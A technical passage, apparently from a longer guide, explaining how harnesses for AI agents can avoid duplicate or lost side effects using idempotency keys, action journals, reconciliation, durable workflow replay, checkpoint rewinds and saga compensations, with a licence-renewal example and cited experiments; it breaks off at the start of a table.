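Developers can still build keys into their own tools. Munjal recommends that every tool with an effect require an `idempotency_key` argument and return the stored result when the same key arrives again. This requires no change to the protocol. But the model normally writes a tool's arguments, and it may invent a new key for each attempt unless the harness supplies one.

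## Choosing a key that stays the same across an agent's retries

An idempotency key protects the $1,200 charge only if every attempt at that charge carries the same key and no other charge does. If *i*(*a*) is the intention behind a request *a* and *k*(*a*) is its key, then for any two requests *a* and *b*

*k*(*a*) = *k*(*b*) exactly when *i*(*a*) = *i*(*b*).

If an agent retries a renewal with a different key, the service treats the retry as a separate purchase and the customer pays $2,400. When an agent reuses a key for a different purchase, the service returns the stored result of the earlier purchase without making a new charge. The response looks like an ordinary success, and the only clue that something went wrong is the old charge's number.

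### Five ways to form the key

The table applies five kinds of key to the renewal, assuming that the payment and mail services both honour keys.

| How the harness forms the key | Client library resends the request | Model writes the same call again | Model rewords the receipt | Customer wants two identical licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, new for each call | Same key | New key, duplicate charge | New key, duplicate email | Two keys |
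| The model's tool-call identifier | Same key | New key, duplicate charge | New key, duplicate email | Two keys |
| Hash of the arguments | Same key | Same key | New key, duplicate email | One key, one charge missing |
| Hash of the arguments and a time bucket | Same key | Same key, unless the bucket has changed | New key, duplicate email | One key if both charges fall in one bucket |
| Task and step | Same key | Same key | Same key | Two keys, if each licence has its own step |

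Client libraries often create random keys automatically. According to AWS's *Ensuring idempotency*, a page about its container service, the AWS SDK generates a token if the developer doesn't supply one. Malcolm Featonby (2021), an AWS engineer, explains in *Making retries safe with idempotent APIs* that the SDK reuses this token for its own retries. This protects against duplicates only until the library stops retrying and returns the timeout to the agent. If the model then requests the charge again, the library treats the request as a new call and generates a new token.

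Model interfaces commonly attach an identifier to each tool call the model proposes, so that the harness can match results to calls. If the harness uses this identifier as the key, the key stays the same each time it reruns that call. But when an agent retries after reading an error, the model proposes the same action in a new call, which has a new identifier and therefore a new key.

A hash is a short string computed from data. The same data always gives the same string, so the harness can recompute a hash of the arguments after a crash without having saved it. This works fairly well for the charge, whose customer and amount should not change between attempts. But the receipt is free text. If the model writes "Thank you for renewing" the first time and "Thanks for your renewal" the second, the hash changes and the customer gets two emails.

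Agents often vary the arguments they pass to tools when they repeat a task. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that they kept to the same sequence of tools more closely than to the same argument values. Differences in arguments had no significant relation to failure (*r* = 0.12), and most variants meant the same thing, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a lookup that ignores case. A key made by hashing the arguments would still treat these as different requests. The paper compared separate runs, and an agent that can still see its first attempt may copy it more faithfully. If the conversation is lost, though, the second attempt is much like a separate run. A harness can convert names to lower case and strip extra spaces before hashing, but this kind of clean-up can't make two differently worded emails identical.

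Hashing the arguments also merges requests that the customer meant to be separate, such as two licences at the same price. Featonby gives the example of a customer who wants two identical virtual servers on Amazon's cloud. Amazon prefers an identifier that the caller supplies for this reason.

Adding the time to the hash can separate such requests. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute the key as

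*k* = hash(agent, action type, payload, time bucket).

If buckets are five minutes long and one begins at 12:05, a charge at 12:04:50 and its retry at 12:05:20 get different keys, although they are only 30 seconds apart. If the first attempt comes at a random moment, a retry after a delay *d* shorter than the bucket length *B* has a *d*/*B* chance of crossing a boundary, which is 10% in this example. A retry after five minutes or more always crosses one. Day-long buckets reduce the chance to about 0.03%, but then two identical licences bought on the same day usually share a key. The wrapper built by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues uses the same key for its original attempt and its own retry, so the boundary matters only when the model makes the call again. Their formula also includes the agent's identity, so another agent that takes over the renewal gets a different key.

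A time window that starts with the first request has no such boundary. Powertools, a toolkit from AWS, hashes a request or chosen parts of it and treats matching requests as duplicates for a set time. Two matching purchases made on purpose within the window are still treated as one, and a retry after the window goes through as a new purchase.

The harness assigns each task and step a key, such as "renewal-8841/charge", that doesn't depend on wording or time. Two licences get different keys even if the customer and price are the same. A receipt keeps its key when the model rewords it, but a service may reject changed content under an old key, so the harness should resend the text of the first attempt instead of the new version.

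The hard part is recognising a step when the agent retries it. In a fixed workflow, a developer names each step in the code, but an agent chooses its own calls. Suppose the harness bases each key on the call's number, and the charge is call 1. After a restart, the agent looks up the customer before charging, so the charge becomes call 2 and gets a new key. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) describes the same problem in programs that language models write. Inserting a call before a completed one shifts every later number, and the program repeats completed work.

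Identifying a call by the code immediately around it causes the opposite error. If the same call appears in two branches of a program, both get the same identity, and the second may receive the first one's result. A declared role such as "the charge for this renewal" stays the same through both kinds of change, but the software running the program can't check that the declaration is correct.

### Choosing what goes into the hash

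For agents, AWS recommends creating the key by hashing the workflow identifier, the type of task and the request body. It warns that using timestamps or random identifiers generated at retry time makes the key ineffective, and calls a stable key the most important detail to get right.

The workflow identifier solves Featonby's problem as long as each licence has its own workflow. If one workflow renews two licences at the same price and the request body doesn't name the licence, all three inputs match, so the second charge is mistaken for a retry and never made. The identifier also has to stay the same each time the same renewal is run. Otherwise, an employee who restarts a failed job from the beginning gives the charge a new key.

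The request body is a bigger problem because AWS assumes that the same logical operation always has the same inputs. That is reasonable when ordinary code rebuilds the request from a database, but not when the request contains a receipt that a model writes again for each retry. For such calls, AWS's recipe works only if the harness saves the first request body and computes every later key from that copy.

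In its general guidance for cloud software, AWS recommends that clients generate a unique token, such as a random identifier, for each request and reuse it whenever they repeat that request. This is compatible with the recommendation above. A random key is safe if the caller saves it before the first attempt and uses the saved copy for every retry, but not if the caller generates a new key each time.

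Another solution is to hash only the fields that identify the intended action. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), each tool declares which of its inputs make up the key, and a repeat within 24 hours gets the stored result. The charge might use the invoice number, and the receipt might use the recipient, the invoice number and the kind of message. The model could then reword the email without changing its key. A developer still has to choose the fields carefully, because without the kind of message, a receipt and a later correction about the same invoice would share a key, and the customer would not get the correction.

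Sometimes the agent should make a new attempt on purpose. If the bank declines the card and the customer provides another, a service that stores errors may return the old refusal if the agent reuses the old key. The harness can create a new key by adding an attempt number to the identifier, as in "renewal-8841/charge/2". It should increase this number only after the service has confirmed that the earlier attempt failed permanently. If it increased the number after every timeout, each retry would again have its own key.

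### How well agents manage keys themselves

Tools can let the model choose the key, and current models do this fairly well. In the experiment with keys on every write, Li added an optional key parameter and a one-sentence explanation to each non-idempotent tool, but did not mention keys in the system prompt. Agents still attached keys in 98% of episodes with a fault, which is why duplicates from late commits and redelivery fell so sharply.

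The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second. Adding a key only to the second attempt doesn't help, because the service cannot connect it to a first attempt that had none. The 98% figure counts episodes, not requests, so an agent could have used a key somewhere in an episode and still left it off the write that was duplicated.

Under LIMBO's ordinary contracts, when a write accepted a key, frontier models attached one in 98% of episodes and weaker models in 85%. Frontier models duplicated only 1.5% of these writes.

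The benefit also held in other harnesses. Li ran GPT-5.6 Sol in the minimal harness and the three commercial products. In each of the four, the model duplicated effects in 35–37% of episodes when few keys were available and in none with keys on every write, even without the guard.

Models tend to have an easier job in LIMBO than in a long-running deployment, because the tasks are fairly short and the experiment doesn't restart an agent halfway. In one published run, Claude Opus 5.5 repeated a timed-out post with the key "lumen-7.11.2-announce-mastodon", and the service recognised the repeat. A key made of the product, version, purpose and platform is easier to reconstruct than a random string, but an agent that had lost its conversation would still have to choose the same words in the same order to reproduce it.

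### When the evidence justifies a retry

An agent that holds a key must also judge whether that key makes a particular retry safe. Liu and colleagues state a general rule for this in RetryBench. Let *o* be what the agent has observed, *c* what the tool guarantees, and *W*(*o*, *c*) the set of situations that fit both. A retry *a* is justified if

Protected(*a*, *c*) ∨ ∀*w* ∈ *W*(*o*, *c*): Terminal(*w*) ∧ EffectFree(*w*).

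The symbol ∨ means "or", and ∀ means "for every". Protected(*a*, *c*) holds if the retry uses a key for which the service guarantees that repeating this operation with this content has no further effect. Without that protection, the original attempt must have ended and left no effect in every situation that fits the evidence.

Suppose the charge was sent with key K1 and timed out, and a search for the charge finds nothing. The request may still be in flight, so the empty search does not justify retrying without a key or with a new key, K2. Retrying with K1 is justified as long as the service still has K1 stored and the request is unchanged. If the original request had no key, adding K1 to the retry does not justify it.

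If the observation contradicts the guarantees, no situation fits both, so *W*(*o*, *c*) is empty. The "for every" condition is then automatically true because there is nothing to check. Liu and colleagues therefore require the caller to treat the contradiction as an error, not as permission to retry.

Models were tested on four simulated software tasks: starting an automated build, opening an issue, publishing a release and posting a review comment. The main studies consisted of 1,728 single decisions. Of these, 960 were about which key to choose, and the other 768 tested how the order of the listed options affected retries when no key was available.

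In the study of retry keys, the prompt said that the original call had timed out and a lookup had found nothing. It gave the original key, such as "key-A", and explained that the service recognises repeats with the same key and content for 24 hours, but does not recognise a repeat sent with a different key. Some prompts also included a second key that was of no use for this request. Agents can encounter such stray keys in tool logs or retrieved examples, although Liu and colleagues do not estimate how often.

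GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra reused the original key in 40 of 40 decisions under every description of the second key. GPT-5.6 Luna's choices depended on the description:

| Description of the useless second key | Luna reused the original key | Luna used the wrong key | Luna left the matter unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |
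| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |

When the prompt called the second key unrelated, Luna caused no duplicates but left almost half of the tasks unresolved, although it had a safe way to finish them. A count of duplicates alone would miss these unresolved tasks.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test on Luna with new phrasings. Luna reused the original key in 27 of 120 decisions when the second key was labelled a possible, potential or proposed recovery key, and in 113 of 120 when it had one of three neutral labels, such as "Another key string". The effect is therefore not limited to one phrase. The words "recovery key" may suggest that the second key is meant for recovery, but the labels also differ in other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

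The key's name mattered too. In the test with the "Unrelated" label, Luna reused the original key in 7 of 20 decisions when that key was "key-A" and in 15 of 20 when it was "key-B". Real keys are usually long and arbitrary, so these numbers may not carry over to them. The models also ran with reasoning switched off and had only one decision to make. Two of the three models made no mistakes, so the result shows that some models can choose the wrong key in some settings, but it doesn't estimate how often agents do so.

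### Who should hold the key

The mistakes in both experiments disappear if the model never handles the key. Li recommends that the harness fix one key per intention and overwrite any key that the model supplies on a repeat. The charging tool then has no key parameter for the model to fill in, and a stray key in the conversation doesn't affect the request.

The harness still has to decide whether a new call is a repeat. If it attaches a fresh key to every call, a retry gets a new key, which is the same problem as with the tool-call identifier. Even LIMBO's guard, which attaches keys automatically, did not eliminate late-commit duplicates. The guard can read a list of the fields that identify what each write is meant to do, and a harness could use such a list to match a new call to an earlier one.

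*Call-Level Revision Contracts* distinguishes cases that such a harness could treat differently:

- If a call has the identity and content of a completed call, the runtime returns the stored result.
- If it has the same identity but different content, the runtime reports an error.
- If it has a new identity, but the same content as a completed call at the same place in the program, the runtime marks it as a possible repeat.
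- If both its identity and its content are new, the runtime treats it as new work.

If the agent requests another $1,200 charge for the same customer under a new step, the customer may have bought a second licence or the agent may have lost track of the first charge. Either sending or blocking the request could therefore be a mistake. Before sending it, the harness can compare the invoice numbers, or ask a person if there are none.

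A harness that keeps keys only in memory loses them when it crashes, but a workflow engine can save them outside the conversation and the harness process. *Idempotency and retries*, which covers AWS's software for long-running workflows, recommends generating a random key in a recorded step and then charging a card in a separate step. After a restart, the engine reads the recorded key, whereas code outside a recorded step would run again and generate a different one. If the crash came before the engine recorded the key, the charge had not started, so a new key does no harm.

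The engine can also derive the key from an identifier it already has. In one of AWS's examples, the key is the recorded step's operation identifier, which stays the same each time the workflow replays. *Agent-First Tool API* lists context-window truncation, where older text drops out of the model's input, among the reasons agents repeat calls. Because the key is in the workflow's records, a repeated call won't charge the card again even if the first charge is missing from the model's input, provided that the harness links the new call to the recorded step.

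Sub-agents that might perform the same action need to use the same key for it. AWS recommends passing the parent workflow's key to them, either unchanged or in a derived form, but this helps only if they derive their own keys from it in the same way. Suppose one sub-agent is renewing an account, another is settling the open invoice, and both try to charge the customer for that invoice. If each adds its own name to the parent key, their keys will differ and the customer will pay twice. Adding the invoice number and the word "charge" instead gives both the same key, so the payment service recognises the second request as a duplicate.

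Passing the parent key unchanged is safe only if each service receives a single operation under it. If a workflow charges two customers, it would send the same key with two different requests, and the payment service would reject the second. Adding parts to the key to distinguish the operations avoids this, but services limit key length. Amazon's container service, for example, accepts up to 64 characters. The harness can hash a longer identifier to fit, as long as every sub-agent builds that identifier in the same way.

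## Recording actions so that interrupted work can resume

After a crash, a harness that saved the key for the $1,200 charge can safely repeat the charge, but only if it also has a record of starting it. A journal provides that record by listing the actions the harness planned, started and finished. The harness keeps the journal in a database or on disk, apart from the model's conversation, so that it survives when the harness stops.

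### Crashing the renewal at each point

The harness has to write to the journal before it acts as well as afterwards. For the charge, it takes five steps:

1. It writes an entry with the renewal's identifier, the full request and the idempotency key, and sets the state to "intended".
2. It changes the state to "in flight" and waits until the database confirms the change.
3. It sends the charge to the payment service.
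4. It records the response and changes the state to "done".
5. It goes on to the licence.

| When the harness crashes | State in the journal | What happened to the card | What the restarted harness can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | No entry | No charge | It never sent the charge and can start normally |
| Between steps 1 and 2 | Intended | No charge | It never sent the charge and can send the saved request |
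| Between steps 2 and 3 | In flight | No charge | The charge may or may not have happened |
| Between steps 3 and 4 | In flight | No charge, one charge, or one still to come | The charge may or may not have happened |
| Between steps 4 and 5 | Done | One charge | It can go on to the licence |

A crash just before or just after step 3 leaves the same "in flight" entry, so the harness can't determine whether it sent the request. More journal entries would not help, because the journal and the card belong to different systems and no single write changes both. A crash could leave an unpaid renewal marked as paid if the harness marked the charge as done before sending it, or leave a charge with no trace in the journal if the harness wrote nothing until the response arrived.

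The harness must wait in step 2 for the same reason. If it sent the charge before the database confirmed the change, a crash could leave the entry at "intended" even though the payment service had debited the card. The restarted harness would then charge the customer again.

After a crash, the journal limits the uncertainty to one action. Suppose it records the charge as done and the licence as in flight, and has no entry for the receipt. The harness then only needs to check the licence. If the licence entry includes the time of the request, the harness can also work out whether the licence service still stores the key and whether any documented limit on pending requests has passed.

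In this investigation, called reconciliation, the harness compares each in-flight entry with the outside system and marks the action as done if the effect exists. If the effect does not exist and can no longer happen, the harness sends the saved request. Otherwise it leaves the entry open. Late commits and lagging reads can make this check unreliable, as they can any read-back. If the service honours idempotency keys, the harness can instead resend the saved request with its original key. If the service supports neither queries nor keys, the harness has to ask a person, who can see from the journal which action to look for.

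A journal without reconciliation does little against duplicates, as Sah and colleagues found with a journal that could not query the services.

### How workflow engines replay recorded steps

Developers can get much of this from a workflow engine with durable execution, which saves a program's progress so that another machine can continue it. The developer writes the renewal as a function and marks each outside call as a step. The engine saves each step's result. After a crash, it reruns the function from the first line but uses the saved results instead of repeating the finished steps.

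Temporal makes a widely used workflow engine, and its *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* shows how this works. Suppose the machine crashes after the charge has finished but before it starts the licence call. Another machine fetches the recorded events and runs the renewal function with its original input. When the function reaches the charge, the engine finds the matching event and returns the saved payment number without calling the payment service again. The engine finds no matching event for the licence step, so it makes that call.

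AWS offers the same mechanism in its durable functions, which replay after waits as well as after crashes. AWS's *Determinism during replay* explains that the service can shut a function down while it waits for a timer or a result, and that the function starts from the beginning each time it resumes. A renewal that waits a day for a manager's approval therefore replays even if nothing has failed.

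Because LangGraph reruns an interrupted step from its beginning, LangChain's *Durable execution* recommends wrapping each outside call inside a step in its own "task", whose result LangGraph saves separately. Developers also choose when LangGraph writes its checkpoints:

- In "exit" mode it saves only when the run finishes, fails or pauses for a person. If the process crashes after the charge and the licence, neither appears in the saved state.
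- In "async" mode it saves while the next step is already running, so a crash can occasionally lose the latest checkpoint.
- In "sync" mode it saves before the next step starts, which costs some speed.

None of these systems can save a result that the step has not yet returned. Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes an example of the "in flight" row of the table, in which a machine completes a step (which Temporal calls an "Activity") and crashes just before reporting it. The event history contains no completion, so the engine runs the step again, which Temporal says can result in duplicate charges.

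Temporal guarantees that a retried Activity will be "observed as completed exactly once", but this covers only what the workflow records. If a crash triggers a retry, the customer may be charged twice even though the workflow records one completed charge. The same can happen without a crash if the payment service takes longer to respond than the timeout the engine uses to detect dead machines.

Because a retry repeats everything inside a step, Temporal recommends splitting the work into smaller Activities, at the price of a longer event history.

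### At-least-once and at-most-once steps

Developers can choose what the engine does with an interrupted step. In AWS's durable functions, the default is at-least-once. The software starts saving a record that the step has started, but runs the step without waiting for the save to be confirmed. If a crash interrupts the step, it runs again on replay. With the at-most-once setting, the software waits until the start record is saved before running the step, much as the harness does in step 2 above. If replay finds a start record without a result, the software raises a StepInterrupted error instead of running the step again.

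The next table assumes that the start record exists, that the payment service ignores keys, and that retries are disabled for the at-most-once step.

| When the crash happens | At-least-once step | At-most-once step |
|---|---|---|
| Before the payment service charges the card | Runs again, one charge | Error, no charge |
| After the charge, before the engine saves the result | Runs again, two charges | Error, one charge |
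| After the engine saves the result | Saved result, one charge | Saved result, one charge |

Both settings apply to a single attempt. An ordinary retry policy can start another attempt after the error, and that attempt will charge the card again. AWS therefore tells developers to combine at-most-once with a no-retry policy. A warning on the same page says that this combination makes the step run exactly once, but the first row shows a case where the charge never happens.

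The default retry policy can repeat an action that should happen only once. Pydantic's *AWS Lambda Durability* explains how to run agents built with Pydantic AI, an open-source framework, on AWS's durable functions. By default, every model request and tool call gets up to six attempts. The page warns that the at-most-once setting alone does not make a tool run only once. Yet one of its examples gives a `charge_card` tool only that setting, so under the default policy an interrupted charge could be sent again.

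An agent can also bypass the setting. If the StepInterrupted error reaches the model as an ordinary tool failure, the model may retry the charge, and the engine would run it as a new step because it has no start record. The harness should therefore catch the error and reconcile the charge before calling the model again.

If the service honours keys and every attempt carries the saved one, at-least-once is the better setting, because nobody has to investigate the interruption.

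### When the model takes a different path on replay

Replay works only if the function calls the same steps in the same order. Temporal illustrates this with a program that draws a random number and waits four hours if it is at least 50. The first run draws 84 and starts the timer. On replay, the program draws 14 and skips the timer, so its next step doesn't match the recorded one. The replay cannot continue, and the engine keeps retrying it until somebody fixes the code.

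A model can cause the same problem as the random number, because it may answer differently when called again. Suppose the renewal agent first chose to charge the card, and the engine recorded the charge. If the engine calls the model again on replay, the model may choose to look up the customer first. Some engines then stop with an error. Pydantic warns that older versions of AWS's software for Python match steps by order alone, so a step can receive another step's saved result. The mismatch usually causes an error, but the customer lookup could in principle receive the charge's result. Versions 2.0 and later compare each step's type and name with the saved ones and stop if they differ.

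The remedy is to save the model's output like any other result. AWS (2026) announced in September that its integration with Pydantic AI makes each model call and each tool call a durable step. On replay, the function receives the model's original decision, such as "charge the card", without calling the model again, and then receives the saved result of that charge. The runtime in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) similarly stores each response under a hash of the request. It does so even when the model's randomness setting is zero, rather than assuming that the same prompt will produce the same text. In its strict mode, replay stops at the first event that differs from the log.

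The engine has to save the model's output before acting on it. If the engine crashes before saving the proposed charge, the model may propose something else next time, but this does no harm because no tool has run yet. If the engine had sent the charge before saving it, the new proposal could differ from what the payment service received. Once the proposal is in the log, the engine resends an interrupted charge with identical arguments, so a key made by hashing the arguments stays the same.

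*LogAct* (2026) objects that durable workflows assume a predefined order of steps and predefined ways to undo them, whereas an agent decides each step as it goes. Recording the model's outputs solves the ordering problem for steps already taken, because the log fixes their order even though no developer defined it in advance. It doesn't help undo an action. After the last recorded output, the model is again free to choose its next step and can request a second charge as a new step.

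Recording also ties a running task to the code that started it. If a developer adds a tool while a renewal waits for approval, the number or order of steps may change, and the replay may fail. Pydantic advises deploying a new version and letting runs already in progress finish on the old one. Its integration also runs an agent's tool calls one at a time, because parallel calls could be given each other's saved results on replay.

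### Preventing a repeat without learning the outcome

Systems usually combine keys, journals and reconciliation, so it is hard to see what each contributes. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, a preprint from November, partly separated their effects by switching components off. The paper's full runtime checks that an action is authorised, reserves an entry in its journal, marks it as in flight, sends the request with a stable key, and records completion. After a crash, it reconciles unfinished entries with the target system. It also stores sealed evidence of each action, a record in which later changes can be detected.

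Xu compared this runtime with three simpler ones that had no journal entries for actions and no protection against repeats. Xu also tested three versions of the full runtime, each missing either the journal, reconciliation or the sealing of evidence. The runtimes acted on a small database, where they could add an alert, create or update a ticket, or move a case from one expected state to another. Xu checked the results against a separate record of what happened in the database.

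The experiment used ten classes of faults:

- an invalid or outdated authorisation;
- a crash after the journal reserved the action;
- a crash while the action was in flight, before the effect;
- a lost or delayed response after the effect;
- a crash after the effect, before the journal recorded completion;
- an error while writing the evidence;
- a failure to record completion;
- a pause, resumption or hard stop;
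- a replayed or redelivered request;
- tampering with the evidence.

Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, and no fault occurred in 4,000 of the trials on each platform. The table gives the main results, which were the same on both. An orphaned effect is one that exists in the target but has no final entry in the journal.

| Runtime | Repeated effects | Orphaned effects | Outcome still ambiguous |
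|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three simpler runtimes | 117 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| Full runtime | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Full runtime without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Full runtime without the journal | 0 of 300 | 170 of 170 | 0 of 100 |

The figures for repeated effects in the first three rows come from crashes after the effect and from replayed requests. Removing reconciliation or the journal caused no duplicates, because the target still recognised the keys. But without reconciliation, the runtime could not resolve any of the 100 cases where it had crashed after the effect. In the renewal example, the customer would have paid once, but the agent would still be unable to determine whether to extend the licence. The version without the journal recovered in 200 of 300 trials, compared with all 300 for the full runtime.

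The 170 orphaned effects follow almost by definition, because a runtime without a journal cannot have a final journal entry. The reconciliation result also depends on a choice in the code. When Xu's full runtime receives a repeated request for an unfinished action, it reports the action as ambiguous instead of sending it again. A harness that sent the charge again with its original key could learn the outcome from the payment service's saved response. The version without the journal lacked the rule that holds back repeats, which may be why it left no outcome ambiguous, although Xu did not test this. Reconciliation is necessary when the service ignores keys, has deleted the key, or returns an old error that may no longer be true.

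Xu could not verify that the lost and delayed responses in the original trials had occurred as planned, so ran a supplement with better logging. In the supplement, the simpler runtimes repeated effects in 66 of 100 trials and the full runtime in none. All the repeats involved alerts and tickets. Changes to a case's state were not repeated, because the target checked that the case was still in its old state and rejected the second attempt. A little over half of the 66 were repeated ticket updates, which may leave the same final value as a single update, so the share of harmful duplicates depends on the mix of operations.

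The protection cut throughput to roughly one-seventh. On Linux, the full runtime handled about 42 operations per second, compared with 319 for the simplest one. On Windows, where it wrote to an external USB drive, the figures were 3 and 21. The median delay on Windows grew by about 91 milliseconds per action, which is small for an agent that waits seconds for each model response, but one action in twenty took much longer. Xu did not measure how much of the slowdown came from the journal, the evidence or the storage.

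The journal itself can also fail. When Xu injected errors into evidence writes, the full runtime left 75 of 100 actions unresolved because it does not mark an action as complete without evidence. In 25 trials across the study, the simplest and full runtimes both produced exactly one effect, but only the simplest finished. A company has to decide in advance whether a renewal should stop when the journal is unavailable or go ahead without a record.

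All the trials reuse the same 96 responses, collected beforehand from two models on 24 constructed cases, so the evidence is narrower than it looks from the number of trials. No model ran during the trials, so they test the runtime but not how an agent would react to an ambiguous result. Everything ran on a single host, against a target that Xu also built. The results from the two platforms show that one program behaves consistently, but they are not independent replications. The code and data are not public. The all-or-nothing results are good evidence of what each component does in this program, but not of how often real agents would fail without that component.

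### When the agent goes back and the world does not

A harness may also return an agent to an earlier point on purpose, because the agent has made a mistake and is stuck. *Safe to Resume?* examined twelve systems and found three kinds of checkpoint, each restoring different things. LangGraph saves the state of the workflow, the coding agent Cline saves project files, and the sandbox provider E2B saves a machine's files and memory. None of these checkpoints can reverse a charge already made through a payment service.

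*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores both an agent's context and its working files to an earlier state. The system saves a checkpoint of both at each model decision. An agent that is stuck picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a short note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files, cuts the context back to that point and adds the note.

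With AgentRewind, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 87.8% of 82 engineering tasks inside a workspace, compared with 62.2% when it could only continue from where it was. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, where the success rate rose from 78.7% to 83.1%.

AgentRewind restores everything before the checkpoint from its log, including the results of tool calls, so it does not send those calls to outside services again. Effects after the checkpoint are missing from the restored context but remain in the world. If the licence service rejects the extension and the agent goes back to a checkpoint before the charge, it can know only from its own note that the customer has already paid.

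This mismatch proved harmful in one of Zhuang and colleagues' own tests. When they restored the context but left the files as they were, agents succeeded 43.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% for agents that never went back. Leaving out the note also lowered success, to 51.2%. These tests involved files, not payments, and did not count duplicate effects. But an outside service, like those files, always stays as it was when an agent's context is restored.

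Repeating an identical request might still be safe, but an agent restored to an earlier point tends to write a new one. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a point before a transfer at a simulated bank. The transfer went through twice in all ten trials, compared with none of ten trials without a restore.

The journal therefore has to stay outside whatever the harness rewinds. *L3M* (2026) describes a runtime with an append-only log, so rewinding adds a marker and erases nothing. The runtime restores files that the agent changed, but it does not undo requests that have already left the machine. With such a log, the harness can find effects that occurred after the chosen checkpoint and add them to the restored context before the model continues. For the renewal, it would add that the $1,200 charge went through and include the payment number. The agent can then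 retry the licence or arrange a refund, but it has no reason to charge the card again.

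## Undoing completed steps when a later step fails

A journal can show that the $1,200 charge went through and that the licence service then rejected the extension because the customer's account no longer exists. Retrying won't help, and the customer has paid for nothing. The harness now needs to refund the charge. The refund is a compensation, a new action that counteracts an earlier effect.

### How a saga works

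A database transaction avoids this problem because all its changes take effect together or not at all. But a long transaction holds database resources and makes shorter ones wait. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of short ones and letting other work run between them. Either every step finishes, or compensating transactions amend what the completed steps did.

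Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, set out the model formally. A saga has steps *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, and each step except the last has a compensation, *C*₁ to *C*ₙ₋₁. The last step needs none because the saga is complete once that step commits. If the saga fails after step *k*, the full sequence of actions is

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₖ, *C*ₖ, *C*ₖ₋₁, …, *C*₁.

The compensations run in reverse because a later step may depend on an earlier one. If an agent creates an account and then attaches a licence to it, it has to remove the licence before it can delete the account.

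Running compensations is called backward recovery. In forward recovery, the harness instead retries the failed step or finds another way to finish the task. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for cloud developers, recommends trying forward recovery first and compensating only when retries run out or the failure is clearly not temporary. In its example, a customer has booked three flights but can't get a room at the chosen hotel. Booking a room elsewhere is usually better than cancelling the flights, but Microsoft says the customer should decide.

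In the renewal, *T*₁ is the charge, *T*₂ the licence extension and *T*₃ the receipt. *C*₁ refunds the charge and *C*₂ restores the old expiry date. If the licence service is down for a minute, the harness retries *T*₂. If the account no longer exists, the harness runs *C*₁ and does not send the receipt.

### Putting the steps in a safer order

An agent that chooses the order of its steps might email the receipt straight after the charge. If the licence step then fails, the agent can refund the money and send a correction, but it can't unsend the receipt. Sending the receipt last avoids this.

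Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* generalises the idea. It puts steps that the system can undo first, then a pivot, which is the point of no return, and then only steps that the system can retry until they succeed. For the renewal, this suggests extending the licence first, then charging the card, then sending the receipt. If the bank declines the card, no money has moved and the harness restores the old expiry date. If the charge succeeds, the harness only has to send the receipt, which it can retry until it succeeds.

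Microsoft requires the steps after the pivot to be idempotent. Sending the receipt meets that requirement only if the mail service accepts idempotency keys. Without them, a retry could send a second receipt, but that is a smaller mistake than charging the customer for a licence they never get.

Suppose banks decline 5% of charges and 1% of licence extensions fail permanently. If 1,000 renewals charge the customer first, 50 stop at the charge with nothing to undo, and about 10 of the other 950 need a refund. If they extend the licence first, 10 stop with nothing to undo, and about 50 of the other 990 need their old expiry date back. Extending the licence first causes about five times as many compensations, but each one only changes a date. It would be the worse order if a customer could download a year's worth of material in the minute before the charge failed.

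### What a saga does not restore

Each step of a saga is visible to everyone as soon as it commits, so a revenue report might count the $1,200 shortly before the harness refunds it. Microsoft calls this a dirty read. One countermeasure is a semantic lock, such as a "renewal in progress" mark on the subscription. It works only if other programs check for the mark and leave the record alone.

Another user or process can also change the same data between a step and its compensation. Suppose the agent moves a licence's expiry date from 31 December 2026 to 31 December 2027, and an employee then adds 30 days to make up for an earlier outage. If the charge then fails and the harness compensates by setting the date back to 31 December 2026, the customer loses the 30 days. Subtracting one year would keep them, but a retry might subtract a second year, so the harness needs an idempotency key or a conditional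 write.

Even a successful compensation doesn't erase every effect of the original step. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site on connecting business software, points out that reversing a bank transfer restores the balance but leaves two transfers on record. A customer who gets a refund may already have had a payment alert from the bank, and somebody has to cover any fee the payment provider keeps. Microsoft gives the example of a cancelled flight that doesn't qualify for a full refund. The business has to decide what counts as an adequate remedy.

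The formal model requires an aborted saga to compensate every committed step, but a real compensation can fail. A bank can't simply reverse a credit if the account's owner has already withdrawn the money. Microsoft advises recording the compensation's progress, making each of its steps idempotent, and alerting a person when retries fail. The refund therefore needs its own idempotency key, such as "renewal-8841/refund". If the harness reused the charge's key, the service might reject the refund as a changed request.

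The sample code in Temporal's *Compensating Actions, Part of a Complete Breakfast with Sagas* logs a failed compensation and continues with the others. This undoes as much as possible, but if the failed compensation was a refund, the customer doesn't get it unless somebody acts on the log entry. Temporal also warns that a time limit on the whole workflow can end it before the compensations have run.

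### Refunding a charge that timed out

A program that registers each compensation only after its step succeeds will miss some effects. If a charge goes through but the response is lost, the program treats the step as failed and never registers the refund. Temporal therefore recommends registering the compensation before the step runs, and making it check first whether there is anything to undo.

Suppose the harness follows this advice and writes "refund the charge for this invoice, if there is one" in its journal before sending the charge at 12:00. The charge times out, and at 12:05 the harness gives up on the renewal and starts compensating. The table compares the recommended refund with one that sends the money back without checking whether the charge went through, assuming the payment service allows such a refund.

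| What happened to the charge | Refund only if a search finds the charge | Send $1,200 without looking |
|---|---|---|
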